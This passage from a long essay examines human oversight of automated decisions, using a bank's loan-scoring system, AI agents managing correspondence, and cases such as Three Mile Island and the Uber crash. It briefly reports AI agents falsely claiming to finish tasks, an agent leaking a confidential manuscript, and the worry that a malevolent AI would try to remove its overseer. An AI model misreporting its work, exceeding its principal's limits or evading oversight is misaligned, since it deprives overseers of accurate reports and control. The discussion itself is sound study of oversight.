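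The lending manager's work doesn't stop a refusal from being solely automated either, because the manager looks at totals, not at any applicant's circumstances. If the manager spots the fault in part-time workers' recorded wages within a week and has it repaired, that is excellent oversight on Salgado-Criado's definition, and it may prevent more wrong refusals than the reviewer does. But the refusals that had already gone through remain solely automated. A bank with ten reviewers who read every file but nobody who looked at the overall pattern would have the opposite problem. It would comply with Article 22, but each reviewer would correct or miss the same fault separately.

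Solely automated decisions may be legal if the bank can show that they are necessary for entering into the loan contract, or if it obtains applicants' explicit consent. The bank would then have to offer human intervention after the decision, and the employee who reconsiders refusals would become the main safeguard. Levitina notes that the guidelines' requirements also apply to this later review, so the employee needs the same authority, competence and access to information as a reviewer who acts before the decision.

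Such a bank might treat its applicants better than one that keeps a nominal veto. If it refuses 4,000 people a month and one in ten asks for a person to reconsider, a single full-time employee could spend 25 minutes on each of the 400 cases, instead of one minute on each of 10,000 files, and could hear what the applicant has to say. But the other 3,600 applicants would get no human attention, and some of them would have had a good case. Even those who succeed will have been without the loan while they waited.

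The arrangement also depends on people knowing that they can ask. Levitina points out that a company can read the GDPR narrowly and conclude that it need not tell anyone about the automation if a person takes part in its decisions. She proposes that companies inform people in every case and explain how much of the decision a person makes. The AI Act's duty to tell people about high-risk systems will partly fill this gap once it applies, but it doesn't require the bank to disclose how many files its reviewer opens. An applicant who is told that "our staff review all decisions" may therefore have no reason to suspect that nobody read their file.

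## Philosophical accounts of when a person really oversees a system

Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that reviewers can have the power and understanding to stop a wrong decision and still let it through. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts motives as part of what makes an overseer effective.

On one account, the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk, so an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions for reliably averting danger. They must have causal power (some action available to them would avert the danger), self-control (they can carry out that action), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation to tell when to act) and fitting intentions (they want to act).

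### Four conditions on the person

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. How much power an overseer needs depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a university admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations and report faults to the provider. A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer no power. Suppose the bank's reviewer changes wrong refusals to approvals, but a nightly update restores every original decision. The reviewer has no causal power over the decisions, despite being well informed, alert and well meaning.

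Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. Overseers need to know only what their job requires. At the bank, a reviewer with a working override button and good intentions will still confirm the system's refusal of a part-time worker if the file shows an income of zero and nothing suggests that this is wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, which is where this error lies.

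People have self-control, in this sense, if they can choose any of the actions open to them and follow through. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't help daydreaming. But a daydreamer also fails to notice danger, so this overseer lacks knowledge as well as self-control. Someone who lacks only self-control would be a person who sees a robot's arm swing towards a colleague, knows where the stop button is and wants to press it, but freezes. Sterz and colleagues count someone who hits the button by reflex as having self-control, although they admit that one could deny that a reflex is a decision.

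An overseer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might override the results whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Conflicts of interest can have a similar but milder effect. A personnel manager who must both invite the best candidates and keep the selection fair may neglect fairness when the two goals clash.

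Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The racist overseer is fully responsible but ineffective because they lack fitting intentions. A reviewer with a minute per file may be neither effective nor responsible, because nobody can fairly hold them responsible for an error they had no time to find. Competence is not a separate condition because it largely consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it.

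The conditions are useful for identifying what helps or hinders an overseer, and Sterz and colleagues discuss sixteen such factors. Some have mixed effects. People who must justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but if the bank demands a written report for every override, a reviewer may let doubtful refusals stand to avoid the paperwork.

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) write in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* that power and knowledge have received far more study than self-control and willingness. They propose group exercises inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions, and tried them in 2024 with a company, a group of researchers and a class of students. Participants wrote down the most serious risk they saw in an AI application and one recommendation, then read these aloud in a circle while the others took notes without commenting. Each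 then chose another participant's recommendation. The participants were discussing a scenario, not overseeing a working system, so the pilots can't show that such exercises would have changed how the Robodebt staff behaved.

### Whether the four conditions suffice

Suppose the bank finds a reviewer who meets all four conditions but has time for only 200 of the month's 10,000 files. If 4% of decisions are wrong and the bank picks the files at random, the reviewer will see about eight of the 400 errors. Even if the reviewer handles all eight perfectly, applicants as a whole are hardly any safer.

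Sterz and colleagues could reply that this reviewer lacks sufficient power over the total risk. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and let the context determine how much of each condition is enough. This reply would preserve the definition but make it less informative. If "sufficient" means "enough to reduce the risk as far as necessary", the conditions suffice almost by definition, and anyone applying them must first decide how much risk is acceptable. Sterz and colleagues consider it important to ask how much effectiveness is enough, but they leave the question open.

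One could also doubt that fitting intentions are necessary. A reviewer who cares nothing about applicants but earns €50 for every confirmed error might catch as many errors as a conscientious colleague. A possible reply is that wanting to catch errors is fitting enough, whatever the motive. But the bank should care about the motive too, because this reviewer will stop looking if the bonus stops and has no reason to report kinds of harm that earn no bonus.

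A harder problem is that the conditions apply to one person at a time. Suppose an analyst at the bank notices that approvals for part-time workers have fallen sharply but has no authority to act, while the lending manager has the authority but never reads the analyst's charts. Together they have the necessary knowledge and power, but neither is an effective overseer. The account allows several people to be responsible for the same risk if each meets the conditions, but Sterz and colleagues say it would need adapting to cover group responsibility.

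### Meaningful human control

Philosophers of meaningful human control look at the whole arrangement of people and machines. The phrase comes from the debate about weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without human intervention. Critics argued that such weapons would be unable to tell civilians from combatants, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies, and that nobody might be held responsible when one killed the wrong people. Article 36, a campaigning organisation with no connection to the AI Act, turned these concerns into the principle that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

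Control had to be "meaningful" because an operator might only press a button when a light came on. But neither policymakers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what would make control meaningful, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help but can't go outside fails the first requirement, because they recognise a reason without being able to act on it. A brainwashed person fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these two requirements into conditions on a system.

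Their tracking condition requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This means that the system would have behaved differently if those reasons, or the facts that matter to them, had been different. Good results are not enough to show this. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, until it turned out that most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. The classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

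The bank can apply the same test. A system that refuses everyone with a recorded income of zero appears to respond to people's inability to repay. But if a part-time worker earns €2,000 a month and the system still records zero, it refuses them despite their income. The bank can also check whether the system's decisions change when the bank's own reasons do. If the board decided to be more lenient during a recession, a model trained on older decisions would keep refusing people until somebody changed it.

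For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system includes the people, rules and surroundings as well as the machine. A lending manager who promptly changes the cut-off is therefore part of the system and helps the bank's lending to track the board's reasons. Because the surroundings count too, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself.

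The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helped design the system, or who uses it, can understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is unable to control the car when it crashes but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

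The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. In one example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes a carmaker that knows the limits of its automated driving system and makes drivers accept responsibility in the terms and conditions, and a driver who accepts it but thinks the car is better than it is. The bank's supplier might likewise know that its model was trained on data from few part-time workers, while the lending manager takes responsibility for the model but believes it treats everyone alike.

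This account is more permissive than that of Sterz and colleagues in two respects. Nobody has to be watching when a decision takes effect, provided that the reasons and the responsibility connect in the right way. A person can also have meaningful control for a bad purpose. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, controls the weapon and is clearly to blame for what it does, but would fail as an overseer under Sterz and colleagues' test of fitting intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such a commander has meaningful control, because they consider it necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

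### Near and distant reasons

People usually have many reasons at once, and a system may respond to only some of them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons on a scale by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake now is a near reason, and the plan to get home safely is a more distant one. A car could brake, merge and give way exactly as its driver wished at each moment and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

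They contrast this with a common engineering notion of control, under which a driver may be in control simply because the car follows the driver's general plans. They think this notion is too weak because it could apply to people who don't understand how the car carries out their plans and are "holding very loose reins".

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells a thought experiment about Lucy, whose self-driving car is taking her home. She wants to drive for a while, so the car hands over the controls. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction ahead, and because Lucy isn't slowing down, the car takes back control. It follows a simple rule, which is to act on a near reason (Lucy's wish to drive) only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distant one (safety).

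The rule works here because the distant reason happens to be the more important one. Suppose instead that Lucy's distant reason is to get to bed early so that she does well at work tomorrow, and her near reason is to stop for a child who has run into the road. Taken literally, the rule implies that the car should not stop. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could avoid this by ranking the safety of other road users above Lucy's career, but then importance, rather than distance, would determine which reason the car should follow.

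### Whose reasons count

At the bank, shareholders want profit, applicants want a fair hearing, and the law forbids discrimination. Version A of the scoring model earns an extra €100,000 a month and leaves a 12-point gap between men's and women's approval rates. It might track the shareholders' reasons perfectly, but whether it is under meaningful human control depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that their definition does not specify whose reasons a system should track, except that they must be human. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the choice "a normative question on which reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree".

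Another philosopher, Veluwenkamp, has tried to narrow the choice by arguing that systems should track only normative reasons, which really do count in favour of an action, and not motivating reasons, which are whatever moves a person to act. The extra profit may motivate the bank's managers without justifying the gap. Kozlovski thinks this goes too far in some cases. A self-driving car should presumably refuse if someone seeking revenge asks it to run over a neighbour's flower bed. But it is much less clear that the car should refuse to drive a gambling addict to a casino to gamble away a child's college fund, however bad the addict's reasons are.

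Veluwenkamp also found a difficulty within the theory, which is that some normative reasons may apply to everybody. If the unfair treatment of part-time workers is a reason for anyone to correct it, a system that corrects it tracks the reasons of the lending manager, the regulator and a passer-by alike. Tracking then can't show who controls the system or who should answer for it. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons reach a system through people's roles. Preventing unfair refusals is part of the lending manager's role but not the passer-by's. They accept that this limits the theory to cases in which somebody holds a suitable role.

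Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons often fail to settle what to do, even when everyone agrees whose reasons count. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but it would be absurd to say that they are exactly equal in value. Similarly, an AI system might recommend giving a donated organ to patient A instead of patient B, citing A's age. If other facts favour B just as reasonably, the doctor can explain why A was an acceptable choice but not why A was chosen over B. A system that gave each reason a numerical weight would always produce an answer, but it might have to assume a common unit of measurement that doesn't exist. It could instead pass such cases to a person, but if they are common, it may have few left to decide.

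This problem is more serious for someone who wants a system to make the best choice than for someone who wants to oversee it. A reviewer can see that a refusal rests on a faulty income record without knowing what the ideal lending policy would be. Kozlovski accepts that ruling out clearly bad reasons may be enough to decide whom to blame. For the remaining cases, the bank can at least make sure that a named person decided how to choose between acceptable options, so that the choice isn't an accident of the software.

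### Overseeing an AI agent in advance

AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, are difficult for every kind of overseer discussed so far to oversee. Baum and colleagues use the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges or declines meetings, and refers important items to her. If it dealt with 40 items an hour, it would handle 320 in an eight-hour day. Checking each for a minute would take her more than five hours, so using the agent might save her little time.

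The group leader can check totals quickly, but she learns too little from them. Suppose the agent declines 30 meetings in a week, each for a sensible reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice, when the diary is already full of meetings with journalists and collaborators. She regards mentoring as one of her main duties, but she cannot tell from any single refusal, or from the total, that the agent is neglecting it. The agent also sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had a plausible reason to ask for it, and the manuscript is no longer confidential by the time the pattern is visible.

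A report that listed refusals by type of correspondent would have revealed the problem with the students only if someone had already decided that students were a group worth watching, and no report could bring the manuscript back. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that the overseer must also set the standards before the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight.

They compare this with ordinary delegation. The management writer Peter Drucker advised managers to set goals and limits beforehand and assess the results afterwards, without interfering in between. A human secretary, however, picks up much of what matters from training, colleagues and conversation. The group leader can't count on an agent to do so, so she has to write it down. Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations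 it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The last part restores some ordinary oversight, since she might require the agent to ask before it declines any student for a second time.

Nobody can write a complete agenda at the first attempt, so the group leader works in cycles. She specifies the agenda, the agent acts under it, and she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Inspection also helps her find out what she thinks. She may not have realised how much she cared about supervision until she saw a week without it. She may also find cases where the agent had to choose between two considerations she had never ranked, which is the situation Kozlovski worries about. The solution is for her to make the choice and write it down for next time, or to admit in the agenda that she hasn't decided.

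In terms of meaningful human control, the agenda is a way to make an agent track distant reasons. To do this, the agenda must be able to express reasons and exceptions, not just fixed rules. The group leader must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, which she could not do if the record were a million machine-readable justifications. Her revisions must also reach the agent before the next inspection. Baum and colleagues believe that deployed agents do not yet meet these requirements in any serious sense. They conclude that if a high-risk agent can't be overseen effectively unless it meets these requirements, organisations should put off using it. They leave open whether the AI Act also forbids its use, which they think should be decided case by case.

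### Answerable without being at fault

Suppose a confidential draft leaks through an exchange that the group leader had no reason to expect from the agent's earlier behaviour. Her agenda was sensible, and she had conscientiously inspected the agent's work and revised the agenda. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for the leak, although many theories imply that nobody is responsible, because she could neither foresee it nor control the message that caused it.

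They call this strict moral answerability. An answerable person owes certain people an explanation and a justification. The answerability is "strict" in the sense that some criminal offences are, because it doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or negligence. It is not the same as blame. The group leader may be able to show that the agenda was right as it stood, that it had a gap nobody could reasonably have expected her to see, that the harm lay outside her role, or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of this is true, she can at least acknowledge the harm and apologise. The collaborator whose draft leaked is entitled to an answer even if she can't reconstruct why the agent sent it.

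The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable for an act only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and the group leader had no such opportunity when the message went out. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group leader had no chance to stop this message, but she had many earlier chances to take precautions against leaks, which is a way of responding to the reasons against a leak.

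The reply is convincing for someone who chose to use an agent and could revise its instructions every week, but less so for a bank employee whose employer assigns them an agent and dictates most of the agenda. Baum and colleagues recognise that employers and regulators may limit what people can write, but they do not work out how this affects the employee's answerability. The collaborator may also want more than an explanation, such as compensation, but Baum and colleagues treat who should pay it as a separate question.

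Sterz and colleagues would not hold the group leader morally responsible for preventing a leak that she couldn't have known about. The two papers, which share two authors, are compatible because a person can owe someone an explanation for a harm she couldn't have prevented.

### Four failures and an illusion

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways anticipatory oversight can fail. The examples in the table are based on the group leader's agent.

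| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She never mentions that supervision matters | The group leader |
| Translation | The system can't put the agenda into a form the agent can follow | "Favour students unless a deadline is close" becomes "accept every student" | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not keep to the agenda | It forwards a manuscript despite a clear ban | The provider |
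| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's record with the agenda | She doesn't read the week's record | The group leader, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

The distinction is useful because the same harm can have different causes. If students go without supervision, rewriting the agenda will help only if the agenda caused the problem. Compliance failures are the best documented. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents in which some falsely reported finishing a task. Several parties may have to answer for the same harm, and each must then answer for it in full.

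One objection is that this paperwork creates an illusion of control. The group leader could tick a box marked "agenda reviewed" every Friday without opening the record, and her university could show the ticks to a regulator. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework can't prevent this, but they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. A real agenda contains reasons and exceptions, which a form filled in for compliance usually lacks. A real inspection examines how the agent behaved over many actions. The group leader also remains answerable even if her paperwork is in order.

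That is only half an answer, since a pretence that is easy to detect can last for years if nobody looks. The tracking condition suggests a more direct check. The university could change one entry in the agenda, for example by telling the agent to give students priority over journalists, and see whether the next week's meetings change. If they don't, the agenda isn't controlling the agent. An agenda that hadn't changed in a year would also be suspicious, because Baum and colleagues expect almost every inspection to turn up something the author left out.

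Their account covers one person who oversees one or more agents. Extending it to several people who share an agent, or to agents that negotiate with each other, would require further work on who is accountable for what. Oversight of this kind also takes a lot of time and attention, and they warn that people without support will fail at it even if the technology is sound.

### What a manager would still want to know

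Salgado-Criado's account has much in common with this. He keeps overseers out of the decisions they check, and Sterz and colleagues list the conflict between deciding and overseeing as one thing that makes overseers less effective. He also wants companies to agree on goals and red lines in advance and then monitor the results, which is close to the cycle of specifying, acting and inspecting. But he describes the goals of oversight as the same as those of the control system, whereas Baum and colleagues expect inspection to show that the goals were incomplete. Their expectation partly answers Ulrich's complaint that Beer's model doesn't explain where an organisation's purposes come from. The answer is only partial because the students can demand a response from the group leader but can't rewrite her agenda.

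The accounts can disagree about the same person. Under the operations-management definition, the bank's lending manager is an overseer because of the manager's position and what the manager can change. But if the manager's pay depends on loan profits, the manager's intentions may not fit the role, and if the manager has misunderstood the model, the tracing condition may fail too. A loan officer who personally decides every application could have all the necessary power, knowledge, self-control and good intentions. Sterz and colleagues say their account doesn't help much in deciding whether something is oversight, and Salgado-Criado would call the loan officer's work control rather than oversight.

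The philosophers say little about staffing, cost or acceptable error, all of which a manager has to decide. Suppose the bank hires ten reviewers at €50,000 a year each, enough to give every file about ten minutes, and they catch three-quarters of the 400 wrong decisions each month without reversing any correct ones. They will correct 3,600 decisions a year for €500,000, or about €139 each, and miss another 1,200. The three accounts provide no way to judge whether that is good enough, or whether an eleventh reviewer would be worth the money.

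If the manager compares the €139 only with what a wrong decision costs the bank, the bank may well decide that ten reviewers are too many. When it wrongly refuses a loan, it loses only the profit on that loan, while the applicant may lose the car they need to get to work. To justify hiring the reviewers, the bank may have to count the applicant's loss as well, which the operations-management definition does not require.

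## Whether the overseer must be human

A bank that pays €500,000 a year for ten reviewers may well ask whether software could check its loan decisions instead. The AI Act would not let the bank replace them entirely with software, because deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people. Salgado-Criado thinks this requirement settles too early whether the overseer must be human.

Salgado-Criado starts from the claim that every decision-making process needs oversight to keep its performance within set limits of accuracy, safety and whatever else matters in that use. He concludes that whoever or whatever does this job best should have it, so whether the overseer is a person, a committee, an algorithm or some mixture is a "subsequent, separate inquiry". For day-to-day operations, he would choose people if they outperform software in every relevant respect, such as speed, reliability,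 cost and precision, and software if it outperforms people in all of them. If neither does, he suggests combining the two.

He gives several reasons to take automated overseers seriously. A person who is ill, badly trained or under pressure from an unscrupulous manager may be less predictable than a program with fixed limits. Regulators can already use AI tools to look for abuses in high-frequency trading, which is far too fast for people to follow. He also doubts that a person could restrain a malevolent AI system, which would probably try to get rid of that person first.

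An automated overseer could catch the fault in the bank's income records sooner than a human. Suppose the fault causes the system to refuse 500 part-time workers a month, or about 24 each working day. A lending manager who sees weekly totals may not notice until the system has refused about 120 of them. A program that compared approval rates every evening could suspend the system after the first day, when it had refused about 24.

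The argument's weak point is the phrase "every relevant respect". If being able to answer for a mistake is one of those respects, software can never outperform people in all of them, and the argument never supports using software alone. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) settles the question by definition, treating oversight as a human capacity for awareness and moral reasoning. The objections below matter more because they give reasons for wanting a human overseer.

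### Someone has to answer for the outcome

If an AI system harms someone, a person or company should have to answer for it, and software cannot. But people can answer for a machine without making its decisions. Salgado-Criado gives the example of a lift. Nobody decides each time whether the lift should move, but if it malfunctions and injures its passengers, the manufacturer, the maintenance company or even the user may be responsible.

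His own interviews seem to count against him, since every company had assigned oversight to a person, mainly so that someone would be accountable. He also reports that no AI system is known to be overseen solely by another digital agent. But accountability requires a person with power over the oversight arrangement, who need not do the monitoring. In the lift example, the maintenance company is accountable because it agreed to keep the lift safe and had the means to do so. The bank's board could be accountable for an automated monitor in much the same way, if it chose the monitor, can replace it and has to explain its failures.

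Adding a human overseer can make accountability worse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Salgado-Criado cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, one of Elish's cases, as evidence of the limits of human oversight. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but Elish points out that other people had designed the control room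 and that managers had put up with a clogged pipe for weeks. The accident is therefore a poor argument for holding the operators mainly responsible. It is a fair argument for automated safeguards, since the automatic system had the reading that the operators lacked.

In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

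The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press reports focused on the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians could not see the fault, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) finds the same mismatch in routine work. Wagner describes border police who search passengers picked out by software. In theory the officers can ignore the software, but he thinks they hardly ever would, and by one estimate an EU border guard has 12 seconds to assess a traveller. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, but he knows of no framework that would make the software's developers liable. Wagner calls such arrangements "quasi-automation". Signs of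 it include people having too little time, training, support, information or authority, having to adapt to the system, and facing heavy liability if it fails. He wants people's liability to match their actual power, and the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation too.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against "scapegoating" people for failures they could not control. Elish still accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't usefully hold a machine to account. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's. The strict answerability discussed earlier requires an explanation even from someone who could not have prevented the harm. However, it concerned a person who could revise the agent's instructions, which the border police mostly cannot do.

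### When software narrows the overseer's choices

A company might let software rule out the dangerous options and leave a person to choose among the rest. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people still feel responsible under this arrangement. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, such as in bad weather, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

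The correct action was available in each of the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. The overall difference between the groups was significant (H = 98.87, p < 0.001, rank-based test), but feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. In the first nine rounds, only the group with one action was more accurate than the others. The software therefore improved decisions only when it left people almost nothing to decide, which was also when they felt less responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all in such cases.

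People can feel responsible for an outcome without being responsible for it. No participant could have prevented the last crash, yet those with several options accepted more of the responsibility for it. They had also made more mistakes in earlier rounds, which may have influenced their answers. Even so, the result should worry anyone who shares Elish's concern, because a company could make its overseers feel responsible by adding a useless second option. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their participants were not professional overseers and no real drone was at risk, so a bank reviewer might react differently.

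### Dignity and the right to a human decision

Some people object to automated decisions even when the decisions are good. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes two versions of this objection. On the strong version, a machine that makes an important decision about someone treats them as an object or a set of data, and a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. On the weaker version, a human makes the process more respectful by doing something for the person affected, such as considering unusual circumstances or listening to a complaint.

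The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds every possible justification for such a right inadequate. He would replace it with a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Huq accepts limits on automation, but according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Right to a Human Regulator*, he bases them on technical and practical grounds, not on an intrinsic moral objection.

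Huq also argues that a right to appeal to a person could increase errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that most complaints about exam grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If the people who hear the complaints give in, more grades will be wrong than before.

The same could happen at the bank. Suppose that 200 of its 4,000 monthly refusals are wrong and 400 of the refused applicants appeal, 20 of whom deserved a loan. The employee who hears the appeals approves 15 of those 20, but also 38 of the 380 who did not deserve one. The number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 223. Huq would have the bank focus on checking and improving the scoring system as a whole, which is close to what Salgado-Criado wants from a lending manager.

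Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend human decisions by arguing that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. This gives only limited support to human review, because they also say that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. They add that automated decisions rely too much on what is easy to quantify. This objection is somewhat weaker now that language models can consider an applicant's letter and not just their income.

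Huq's argument does not refute the strong version of the objection, because someone who holds it would accept a few more errors to have a human hear their case. But other applicants would rather have the more accurate decision. Dignity may therefore be a better reason to let people ask for a human decision than to impose one on everybody.

Dignity is also a reason to have a person in a particular role. Replacing the employee who listens to loan applicants with software might harm their dignity, but replacing the lending manager, who sees only totals, would not. Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar view from the legal side in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He concludes that the existing right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" instead of a general right to a human in the loop. At the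 bank, people might set the lending rules beforehand, hear complaints afterwards and supervise the whole operation.

### Good outcomes and rightful decision-makers

Salgado-Criado compares the dispute over human oversight to a debate in democratic theory over output legitimacy, which depends on whether decisions have good results, and input legitimacy, which depends on whether the right people made them. A dictator who governs well has only output legitimacy, and one could say the same of a flawless automated judge.

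The argument is most persuasive in the courts. In a review of Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's article on "role-reversible" judgment, published on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, the reviewer argues that under the rule of law, anyone who dispenses justice must be someone who could also be subject to the laws they apply. A sentencing program can't be put on trial as a judge can. Crootof and colleagues think there may be good reason to keep judges at the centre of sentencing even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately, and they note that France bans automated decisions in the judicial context.

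The argument is weaker for a reviewer of a bank's loan decisions. No voter or applicant chose the reviewer, whose authority comes from the bank's right to decide, within the law, how to lend its own money. The bank could delegate that authority to software as easily as to an employee. Applicants can reasonably demand that legislators decide which grounds for refusing a loan are acceptable, and that somebody with proper authority sets the bank's limits. Once people have made those decisions, a program could check whether the bank follows them.

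A human overseer might still make the bank's decisions seem more legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite a study that found people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, although the source of the data mattered far more. But a powerless employee who signs the letters could give the same impression, so if the appearance of legitimacy were enough, the bank would have no reason to let its reviewer open the files.

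### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

An automated overseer may fail in the same cases as the system it checks. Suppose the bank's system makes 400 wrong decisions a month and a checking program catches 75% of errors in tests. The bank would expect 100 errors to remain. But if 200 of the 400 come from the faulty income field, and the program reads the same field, it may catch none of those. If it catches 150 of the other 200, the bank is left with 250 errors and cannot tell this from the test results.

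People and machines often make different mistakes. Wagner points out that self-driving systems tend to misidentify objects, while human drivers struggle to pay attention for long periods. A human and a machine together might therefore catch more errors than either would alone. But Wagner also says that this difference makes a machine's errors hard for people to predict, so a human overseer may not know where to look for them.

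An overseer protects the bank by having different information and different weaknesses from the system, and a human does not necessarily have either. A program that compared the income field with applicants' bank statements would catch the fault that a reviewer who sees only that field would miss. Long experience can also make people miss what the system misses, as with the intensive-care clinician described earlier.

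Adding more safeguards does not necessarily help either. Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system. But two days before the accident, workers had left some valves closed after a test, which blocked the backup supply of cooling water, and nothing in the control room showed that the valves were shut. Salgado-Criado's requirement that an overseer be independent ought to apply to software too. The bank could buy its checking program from a different supplier, give it separate data and regularly test it on known faults. Someone would still have to notice if both programs went wrong together, which is a good reason to keep a person at some higher level. How well people would do this is again a question of performance.

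### Nine reasons for including a human

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers rarely say what they want a human in the loop to do. They identify nine possible roles, and one person may fill several. The answers in the table's right-hand column follow from the arguments above and are not theirs.

| Role | What the person is there for | Could a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To correct errors and bias, and fit decisions to individual circumstances | Yes, if it does so better |
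| Resilience | To take over or stop the system in an emergency | Yes, and often faster |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | Partly; it can state reasons, but people may not accept them |
| Dignitary | To treat the affected person with respect | Not on the strong version; partly on the weaker one |
| Accountability | To bear liability or blame | No |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks, or to represent human values | It could be evidence of a precaution, but not of human involvement |
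| Friction | To slow the system down | Yes; a timer would do |
| "Warm body" | To keep a human job | No, by definition |
| Interface | To help people use the system | Usually, though some people will want to hear bad news from a person |

Most people have the corrective role in mind, and it can matter a great deal. In Michigan, a system that accused people of unemployment fraud was wrong in 93% of cases when it worked alone and in 44% when a person reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have been easier, though, and 44% is still a dreadful error rate. A better program might have helped more than a reviewer did. For resilience, the Uber crash suggests that the best backup may be a machine, since the automatic braking that had been disabled would probably have acted when the safety driver did not.

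The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies decisions only needs to understand them. A person who is there only to absorb liability needs no power, which is a good reason to make companies state which role they intend the person to fill. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could fine companies that refuse, or presume that they are acting in bad faith.

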